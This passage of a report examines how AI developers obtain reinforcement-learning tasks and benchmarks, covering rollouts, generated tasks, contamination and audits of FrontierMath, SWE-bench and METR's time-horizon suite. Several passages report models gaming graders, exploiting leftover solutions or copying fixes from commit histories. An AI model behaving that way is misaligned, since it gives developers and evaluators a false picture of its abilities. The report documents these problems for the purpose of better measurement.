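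Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics brought only slight gains in code and science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Reusing tasks can therefore reduce the number needed in one field, but a developer still needs tasks in every field where it wants its models to improve.

Another way to use compute in place of tasks is to make more attempts, or rollouts, at each one. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 rollouts per task. They continued its training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per task.

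| | Before | 16 rollouts, after 134 more hours | 512 rollouts, after 98 more hours | 512 rollouts, after 174 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 61.69 | 62.02 | 62.62 | 63.03 |
| Code score | 52.00 | 52.74 | 53.31 | 54.20 |
| Score on reasoning puzzles | 61.29 | 61.45 | 62.71 | 63.09 |

The larger groups gave better results in less time and with far fewer task draws. The 174-hour run drew a task about 24,000 times, compared with 274,000 times in the run with 16 rollouts. A larger share of its attempts also came from groups with mixed results (62% compared with 41%).

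The gains were small, though, between one and about two points. On some tests neither method brought consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for the hardest problems. Khatri and colleagues found that varying the group size between 8 and 32 rollouts made almost no difference when the total number of rollouts stayed the same. Any benefit may therefore require much larger groups, which take a lot of compute when each rollout is half a million tokens long.

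### Where more practice stops helping

Khatri and colleagues studied what happens when a developer keeps adding compute without adding tasks. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the collection repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source. Its pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

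R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is about 2, close to the value for their best method, the model makes 80% of the possible gain with twice C_mid, 94% with four times and 98% with eight times, which leaves little to gain from more practice.

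Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in their largest run, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. The best method they tested had a ceiling of about 61%.

This ceiling may not mean that the model had exhausted its collection of tasks, because other changes also raised it. A larger model needed only a sixth of the compute to overtake the small one, and its ceiling was much higher. Using longer rollouts and dropping problems that the model already passed at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. The experiment never varied the number of problems, so it can't show how much new tasks would have helped. The paper lists that question as future work.

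Many training runs may never reach such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau appears only late in training, well beyond the reach of most developers with limited compute. Before then, each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the score. Extending this simpler pattern predicted scores reliably up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. The leading developers have the most compute, so they are the most likely to reach a plateau and need new tasks.

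### A flow with a rising price

Hard tasks come mostly from new production, at a rising price. Models can outgrow the mathematics and coding problems already online, but experts can keep making harder tasks as long as they can find problems that models fail and can check the answers. A shortage would therefore raise prices and slow deliveries, with no particular date on which the tasks run out.

By a rough calculation, experts could now produce just under 2 million eight-hour tasks a year. This assumes that DePue's $7 billion is right and that two thirds of it goes to experts at an average of $100 an hour, which pays for about 47 million hours of work a year. It also assumes that they take 24 hours to make each task and do nothing else. At that rate, making 11 million tasks would take nearly six years. Spending $100 billion a year would cut this to about five months if wages stayed the same,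 but the extra demand would probably raise wages, and the vendors would have to check 14 times as much work.

Useful tasks should also become more expensive as models improve, because harder tasks take longer to make or require rarer expertise. Developers can reduce the cost by reusing tasks, sharing them with each other and having models attempt each one more times, but none of this produces the harder tasks needed to train better models.

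Buying new tasks is still far more practical than paying people to write pretraining text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a year of mass writing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That money could buy many times the number of eight-hour tasks in Mechanize's estimate, if vendors could find enough experts and check their work.

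## Whether tasks can be generated automatically

Programs and language models can also write tasks. In one case, each task cost about a dollar, a tiny fraction of what experts charge. If these tasks train models as well as human-made ones do, DePue is wrong to assume that tasks have no cheap replacement.

Prompts are easy to write, but a task also needs a correct answer or a way to recognise one. Methods for generating tasks differ mainly in where they get that answer or check.

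| Method | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Procedural puzzles | A program that solves or checks the puzzle |
| Replication training | The behaviour of existing software |
| Gaps in ordinary text | The passage that a model removed |
| Tasks in live software | A model-written check of the software's final state |
| Formal proofs | A program that checks every step |
| Tasks a model sets itself | Running code that the model wrote |

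### Puzzles with a solver

A procedural puzzle comes from a short program that picks random numbers, puts them into a question and checks the answer. The grid task described earlier, in which the solver finds the path with the lowest total, works this way. Once the program is written, it can produce new grids with almost no further work or computing.

To get many such programs, He and colleagues started with about 100 keywords and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight puzzle programs for each. The model then reviewed the programs and rejected those with unclear questions or loopholes. It also attempted the puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and the team dropped any program whose puzzles didn't get harder at higher levels. This left 418 of the roughly 800 programs.

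The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 puzzles from these programs. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, even though the training included no ordinary mathematics problems.

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from competition programming problems, which already have known solutions. For each problem, a model writes a program that generates random inputs. Several independent solutions run on those inputs, and if they agree, their output counts as the correct answer. The team turned 4,973 problems into 2,739 environments.

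These environments also adjust to the model during training:

new level = old level + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

Suppose the target is 50%, β is 1, and the model solves 80% of the puzzles at level 2. The level rises to 2.3, so the next ten puzzles include seven at level 2 and three at level 3. A collection that adjusts this way becomes too easy more slowly than a fixed one. But each environment has a maximum level, because the puzzle must fit in the prompt and the solution must finish running in time.

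### Existing software as the answer key

Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model reproduces an existing program. A developer picks a program, such as a command-line tool that encrypts files, and writes a detailed specification of what it does. The model writes its own version without seeing the original. A grader runs both programs on the same inputs and passes the model's version if it behaves identically.

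The original program can supply the right output for any input, so nobody has to work out the answers. There is also a lot of software to copy, and some would take a person months to rebuild. Barnett and colleagues expect such tasks to train models to follow long instructions exactly and notice and correct their own mistakes.

They also acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering work, and that programmers rarely need to copy a program exactly. The specification has to describe every behaviour the tests check, including any bugs in the original, or the grader will reject reasonable work. The method would also reward only matching the original's behaviour, not the clean design that METR's reviewers wanted. Their essay is a proposal and reports no training results.

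### Gaps in ordinary text

*Golden Goose* makes tasks from text that has no checkable answer. One of its examples is a textbook solution explaining why copper sulfate turns dark blue when someone adds ammonia. GPT-5 removes an important step, here the equation for ammonia reacting with water, and writes several plausible but wrong equations. The model in training is given the rest of the solution and has to choose the missing step from nine options. The grader only compares the model's choice with the original step.

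The method produced more than 700,000 tasks from mathematical proofs on a web forum, university textbooks, and coding problems without tests. The team then trained two models on these tasks after both had stopped improving on an existing collection of 136,000 tasks.

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got mixed results on only about a quarter of the old tasks. Another 1,100 hours of chip time on those tasks raised its scores by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in code and 0.13 in science. With the new tasks added, the same amount of training raised them by 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points.

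A model with 4 billion parameters stopped improving after only about 300 steps. The table shows its average scores at that point and after further training.

| | After 333 steps on the old tasks | 156 more steps on the old tasks | 270 more steps with new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
| Code | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| Science | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |

The run with new tasks was longer, but the other run was already getting worse in two of the three subjects. This is good evidence that a shortage of useful tasks had held these models back and that generated tasks relieved it.

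The paper also reports that the smaller model got mixed results on about 70% of the new tasks. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model can guess. With nine options and 16 rollouts, the chance that random guessing produces both a pass and a fail is:

1 − (1/9)^16 − (8/9)^16 ≈ 85%

The test scores are stronger evidence, since most of those tests aren't multiple choice. However, a model much more capable than the one being trained wrote the questions. A frontier developer has no stronger model to write questions, and the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from questions it wrote itself.

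The method also worked on a subject with no public RLVR tasks. The team made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from web pages, and 100 training steps raised the larger model's average on three tests by 4.44 points. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test, where the score rose by more than 10 points. Scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

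### Tasks that models write inside live software

Office tasks are harder to generate because they need a working program, suitable files and a custom grader. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VeriGen that gives this work to several language-model agents. One agent reads an application's documentation, explores the application and proposes a task with a grader. For example, it might propose changing the style of all the text in a presentation, with a grader that opens the saved file and inspects every piece of text.

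A second agent reads the task and looks for ambiguity or faulty logic in the grader. A third tries the task in the live application to see whether the goal is reachable and the grader responds correctly. The first agent then uses their feedback to revise the task.

VeriGen also uses the results of training to make new tasks. When a model fails a task, the system finds the first wrong step and makes easier tasks from parts of the original. When a model succeeds at several related tasks, the system combines them into a harder one. These additions raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 64.6% to 68.7%. Before any of this training, the model scored 43.9%.

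In their summary, Lv and colleagues report over 24,000 "verifiable tasks" and nearly 3,000 "high-quality RL tasks". In their analysis, they describe the larger group as candidates, of which only about one in eight passed every filter. A task can have a working grader and still be ambiguous, too easy or too hard. The researchers put the cost at about $1 per accepted task. If that figure applies to all 24,000 candidates, each task good enough for training cost about $8.

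The remaining errors are more worrying than the price. Experts reviewed 160 attempts at generated tasks and agreed with the graders on 82.5% of them. But most of those attempts succeeded, so this figure hides how often the graders passed failed ones. The experts judged that 43 attempts had failed, and the graders had passed 11 of these, including 9 of the 18 failed attempts at desktop tasks. These samples are small, but if graders accept a quarter of failed attempts, most of the passes on hard tasks will be wrong. The model's large gain on OSWorld shows that training can work despite such errors, at least for common desktop tasks.

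An agent that writes both a task's solution and its grader tends to produce a faulty grader that checks whether others followed the agent's own procedure. To prevent this, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, have one agent build the starting state and a solved state, while another writes the grader from the prompt and the two states, without seeing how the first agent made them. The agents repeat this until the grader correctly distinguishes the two states. Language models then vote on the quality of each task, and a capable model attempts it to confirm that it can be solved.

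The result was 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications, which agents also built. Each imitation can support many tasks because its contents are easy to change. An email site, for instance, can start with an empty inbox or hundreds of unread messages.

After training on about 11,000 of these tasks, the team's smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and a larger one rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the models also imitated successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Imitation alone left the smaller model at about 53%, so it doesn't explain that model's gain.

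### Repairing broken websites

Language models can easily generate a website that looks right but doesn't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites with 6,842 tasks and found that a user could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The average site had 12.4 faults, including dead links, invalid values and pages that contradicted each other. Missing buttons or steps were less common but were the most likely to make a task impossible.

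Their system uses ordinary programs to check links and databases, and language models to check content and whether each task is possible. It repairs only the faulty parts and then checks again. After three rounds, the share of feasible tasks rose to 90.7%, and the full method reached 94.8%. This took 18 minutes per site. Simple rules alone reached only 53.2%, because a site can have working links and still lack the button that submits an order.

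The repairs also improved training. An agent trained on the repaired sites completed 58.7% of tasks on new sites, compared with 38.5% when the team left out the check for impossible tasks. The agent had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a large language model.

### Formal proofs and tasks a model sets itself

In a formal proof task, the prompt is a mathematical statement, and the model writes a proof of it in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean can grade the proof by checking that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model could write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n).

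A language model can produce new statements by translating textbook problems or changing known theorems, but the proof checker can't check whether a translation is faithful. If a mistranslated statement assumes that a number is both even and odd, a model can use the contradiction to prove any conclusion. The checker also can't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones.

VeriGen's tasks include some in Lean. Experts reviewed ten attempts and found that the graders passed no failed proofs but rejected two that the experts accepted. The trained model with 9 billion parameters solved 19.0% of the Lean tasks in a science benchmark, compared with 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.3% for people.

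Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, has one model both set and solve tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates turns the input [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that produces it, or writing a program that matches several examples of inputs and outputs. The computer checks all three kinds of answer by running code.

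To encourage tasks useful for training, the method rewards the model for setting problems that are hard for it but sometimes solvable. If the pass rate is p, the reward is 1 − p, or zero if no attempt passes, so a problem with a pass rate of 25% gets a reward of 0.75. The method needs no outside collection of tasks, but it does not reward problems for being useful outside training. Xu and colleagues warn that in this kind of self-practice, the model generating the problems limits their difficulty, and that the problems can drift until they are all too easy or too hard.

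### How Xiaomi makes coding tasks

Most of these experiments used small models, but *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi generated tasks for a model with about a trillion parameters. It made coding tasks in five ways:

1. Xiaomi collects proposed code changes from GitHub. The issue that led to a change becomes the prompt, or a language model writes a prompt from the change without giving away the solution.
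2. Employees contribute real requests from their work, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, and agents write tests for them.
3. Some tasks give the model a detailed specification with many constraints to turn into working code.
4. A tool called CodeMidas finds a feature in existing code and turns its behaviour into a specification and an environment. It needs no record of how programmers developed the feature.
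5. For longer tasks, agents keep adding requirements and make different parts of the change depend on each other.

Xiaomi is a large developer with five ways to generate coding tasks, but it also used public collections and licensed tasks from vendors, so it evidently still found some tasks worth buying.

Xiaomi then checked the graders extensively. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and another agent compared the grades with its own judgement of the work. If a task had a reference solution, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times to find any with inconsistent results. A separate agent searched the environments for ways to cheat, such as finding a leftover copy of the solution. This search found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training, and the team kept repairing and retesting the environments until no more turned up.

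Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. For a smaller model, it cost $0.9 million and raised the score from 48.7 to 65.7. Generated tasks can be part of successful training at this scale, but the runs mixed tasks from many sources, so the gains don't show how much the generated ones contributed.

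### Whether gains continue with more tasks

Wang and colleagues argue that generated tasks are far from reaching their limit. They cite SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, two systems for producing software engineering tasks, as evidence that performance improves log-linearly with the number of tasks, even at tens of thousands. They cite a similar trend for command-line tasks.

A log-linear trend means that each doubling of tasks adds about the same number of points. Suppose a doubling adds 2 points and a developer has 10,000 tasks. Gaining another 10 points would take five doublings, for a total of 320,000 tasks. The extra 310,000 would cost about $2.5 million at $8 each, but $310 million at $1,000 each. DePue describes a growing demand for data, and developers could afford to meet it for longer if tasks were cheap to generate.

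Wang and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence for the trend. They trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the largest collection gave the best results, with no sign of levelling off. But they ran each size only once, and three sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve. A trend at tens of thousands of tasks also doesn't show what happens at the 11 million long tasks in Mechanize's estimate.

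A large set of tasks can still have little variety. A 4-by-4 grid filled with the digits 1 to 9 has about 1.9 quadrillion versions (9^16), yet one method solves them all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an environment with endless problems still has a limited set of patterns to learn. When He and colleagues used more kinds of puzzle but kept the total number of puzzles the same, results improved.

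Adding more puzzles also can't cover every subject. *Golden Goose* compared its tasks, which are made from text, with RLVE, a collection of hand-built puzzle environments, using the same amount of computation for each. RLVE helped a lot in mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.62 points, while the tasks made from text raised it by 3.48. It is easy to write a program that generates sums, but there is no obvious way to write one that generates medical cases with correct diagnoses.

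For web and office tasks, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training models on successful attempts from either 10 or 80 environments. With 3,000 attempts in each case, using 80 environments helped only modestly. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped more. They conclude that more attempts can't make up for a lack of variety, but they didn't train a model on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments, which would test this directly.

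Wang and colleagues' models improved less on unfamiliar software. On WebArena, a benchmark with websites the models hadn't trained on, the smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0, compared with 7.6 and 10.4 on OSWorld-Verified. WebArena's websites are themselves copies, so real work could be harder still. The imitation applications leave out logins, slow connections, connected services and rare server failures. Their graders also check only the final state, so an agent can pass by deleting and recreating a file when it should have made a small edit.

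### Setting, checking and solving a problem

Generated tasks may be able to teach a model things beyond the ability of the model that wrote them, because setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. The setter can start from the answer. For example, it can multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633, then ask for the two factors. With large enough primes, the setter could not find the factors from the product alone, but it can still check an answer instantly.

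Software tasks can also be generated automatically. An agent can remove a feature from a working program for another model to restore, with the program's existing tests as the grader. Xiaomi's security tasks use bugs already found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source software for faults. The model has to write an input that makes the program crash, which can take great skill, but the grader only has to compare the type and location of the crash with those of the known bug.

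A study by He and colleagues tested whether easy checking improves training. When programs checked the answers, training raised the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 14% relative to its starting score. When a language model supplied the answers without using code, the improvement was 4%. The gain was probably smaller because a language model can get a long calculation wrong.

This advantage disappears when a good answer is as hard to recognise as to produce. To notice that a legal argument omits a precedent, a checker has to know the precedent exists. An agent can invent a research question, but others may need years of work to judge whether it was worth asking. Starting from the answer can also produce problems that are hard for uninteresting reasons. For example, factoring large numbers would give a model endless difficult tasks but little skill in managing a project.

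Filtering generated tasks also brings back some of the limit. When no model can solve a task, the developer can't easily tell whether it is hard or broken. He et al. therefore dropped puzzles that Claude always failed, and Wang et al. required a capable model to show that each task was solvable. Those rules are sensible for training a weaker model, but a frontier developer using them could discard the tasks its best model needs. A reference solution avoids this problem, and tasks generated from their answers come with one.

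Models trained on generated tasks don't appear to be strictly limited to the ability of existing models. Lv and colleagues' model with 9 billion parameters scored 68.7% on OSWorld, ahead of the 62.9% they list for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about half of a sample of VeriGen's tasks. Training on generated tasks therefore took a small model past a much more general one in a narrow area. It is still unclear whether such training can take the best general model well beyond its present ability.

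### When cheap tasks waste compute

Mechanize's argument that cheap tasks waste compute applies most strongly to generated tasks. Erdil and colleagues estimate that a single long task uses $2,400 of compute. With compute included, a $1,000 human-made task would cost $3,400 and an $8 generated task would cost $2,408. The generated task is better value only if a model learns at least 71% as much from it as from the human-made one (2,408 ÷ 3,400).

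The price of a task matters more when the task is short. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the compute falls to $480 and the totals become $1,480 and $488, so a generated task has to teach only a third as much to be equally good value. Cheap generation is therefore most useful for short tasks, where a developer can tolerate some poor ones.

Developers can avoid part of the waste by dropping bad tasks after one try. Xiaomi, for instance, discards groups of rollouts with identical grades. But by then it has already spent the compute on those rollouts, and the filter would miss a faulty grader that produces mixed results. For long tasks, careful checking can easily be worth more than the cost of generating the task, and the main saving comes from automating the checks as well.

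## Tasks kept back for measuring models

A developer that can generate training tasks cheaply still needs held-out tasks, because a model may pass the ones it has trained on from memory. Measuring a model takes far fewer tasks than training it. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points with 500 tasks and 2.2 points with 2,000. Measuring a model therefore takes far fewer tasks than training one, since Mechanize's estimate for a single training run was 11 million eight-hour tasks. But held-out tasks have to be better, because training can work despite some faulty tasks, while every faulty task in a small test distorts the score. They must also be hard enough that the best models still fail some of them.

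Text is much easier to keep back than tasks. Anything people write after a developer has collected its training data can test how well the model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved over time. But good prediction doesn't show whether a model can do a particular job, so developers still need tasks to test that.

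### How solutions get into training data

Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions have entered a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident when a benchmark uses public material. For instance, many developers train models on the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which isn't explicitly requested in the problem description. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

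OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had seen the fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks had leaked or how many points this added to any model's score.

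Even an unseen task can be a poor test of general ability if the developer has trained the model on many similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of METR's long tasks, many of which are in cybersecurity and machine learning, fields that developers deliberately train for. A high score is good evidence of skill in those fields but weaker evidence of skill in others.

### How quickly models outgrew hard benchmarks

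A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reached that point in little more than a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

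Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the correction, which changed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public and don't normally count towards scores, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the other 41. A score of 5% on the original set means solving two or three problems. Even if all three were among the 31 that needed no correction, the score on those 31 would be under 10%, so the correction probably explains little of the rise.

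OpenAI, which developed GPT-6 Astra, commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified looked slower, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation.

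### What audits found

Faulty tasks can make a model look worse or better than it is. The table compares audits of these three benchmarks. Epoch AI checked its own benchmark, and OpenAI checked the other two.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Reviewers | Tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The whole set of 350 | AI-assisted review, then people | 147, or 42% of the set |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs | At least six engineers per task | 82, or 59.4% of those examined |
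| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which an automated filter had flagged | AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200, or 27.4% of the set |
| SWE-bench Pro | The same 286 | Five engineers per task | 249, or 34.1% of the set |

Earlier checks of FrontierMath missed most of its errors. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for Epoch AI, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, about eight times the estimate from the random sample. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The faulty version was therefore more reliable for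 ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified covers only problems that OpenAI chose because its model often failed them, and a faulty test is a common reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that passed all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so the apparent slowdown near 81% may have come largely from the benchmark. Before releasing the set in 2024, OpenAI had already paid for a review in which three engineers examined each of 1,699 candidate problems.

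This way of choosing problems is good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding tests that accept bad work, because models tend to pass those tests. In METR's review, described earlier, project maintainers found many changes that passed the tests but weren't good enough to merge.

The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is suspiciously high. It means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, but the agents chose this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. In the rest, models may have guessed an unstated requirement or already had the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding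 test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures fall to between 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range, if we exclude tasks whose main fault was an overly lenient test.

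### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR tracks progress with a measure that depends on having tasks of many lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this form to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. To estimate h reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks shorter and longer than h, including some too long for the model.

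METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and that the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

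METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. When there are only five tasks, passing one more raises the pass rate by 20 points. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs can't replace more tasks because a model often gets the same result on every run. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

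In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If so, the 16-hour limit came from the old task suite, not from what models could do.

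Long tasks are hard to time as well as to write. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. If three people attempted each of 30 forty-hour tasks, the work would take 3,600 hours and cost $360,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. A developer could easily afford that, but it would be harder to design coherent tasks of that length and find people who can finish them.

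*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that no human completed some of METR's tasks, so their lengths are estimates. If METR's human times were consistently off by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data therefore show how fast models improve more reliably than how long a task they can do.

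Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

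### Other sources of unseen tasks

Some of the methods that produce training tasks can also produce tests. METR has reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. As in replication training, the original program defines the correct behaviour. If that program is public, though, its code may be in the model's training data.

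Measurement needs few tasks, so people can grade them by hand, including tasks that no program can check. Hand grading would be far too slow for most reinforcement learning. In one task in METR's update, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the models' work.

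Everyday work also provides a steady supply of new tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers this kind of evidence because automatically graded benchmarks favour clean, well-defined tasks and so overstate what models can do in practice. But the mix of work changes from month to month, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

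Open mathematical problems need no known solution if a program can check the answer. For example, Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other positive fifth powers. In 1966 two mathematicians found a counterexample by computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check the answer, and nobody could have leaked it beforehand because nobody knew it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set applies this idea to 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of problems.

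A score of zero on such problems could mean that the model is weak or that the problems are far beyond anyone, and some may have no solution of the kind the grader accepts. Others may already have a solution in an obscure paper. Once somebody publishes a solution, the problem is no longer a clean test for later models, so a set of 68 has fewer usable problems after each success.

Credit can also be hard to assign when people and models work together. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if the proof holds up, it doesn't show how much Claude could have done alone.

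### How poor measurement could slow progress

A shortage of good tests can hide progress without slowing it. If two models both score 98%, one may still be much better at problems harder than any in the test. A plateau on a saturated or faulty benchmark is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped working.

Developers also use held-out tasks to choose between training methods, and bad measurements can lead them to choose the wrong one. Suppose one method raises a model's true pass rate from 60% to 64%, while another raises it to 62% but uses data containing some of the test solutions, which adds 5 points to the score. The developer sees 64% and 67% and chooses the worse method. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities in this way, though its audits don't measure how much such mistakes have slowed progress.

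Developers can keep back some of the private tasks they buy or make, as Khatri and colleagues did with 1,000 of their mathematics problems. The leading developers may therefore still have good tests even though public benchmarks are saturated, but people outside those companies have fewer alternatives.

Making training tasks and making benchmarks also draw on the same expertise. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at making training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. Hiring them to make training tasks could leave fewer people to make benchmarks.

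## How a shortage of text and a shortage of tasks affect each other

A shortage of new human work could limit pretraining and reinforcement learning at once, depending on how much of the material for tasks is already in the stock of text and how each stage of training changes what the other can achieve.

### Where tasks come from

| Source of tasks | What the text stock already contains | What a developer has to add |
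|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | Most published problems, often with solutions | A program that compares answers |
| Textbooks | Books that are online or that a developer has scanned | An answer key or rubric |
| Public repositories | The code, its tests and discussions about it | A working copy of the software |
| Commercial software | Manuals and help pages | Access to the program, or an imitation of it |
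| Experts' time | Only what experts have published | New problems, solutions and graders |

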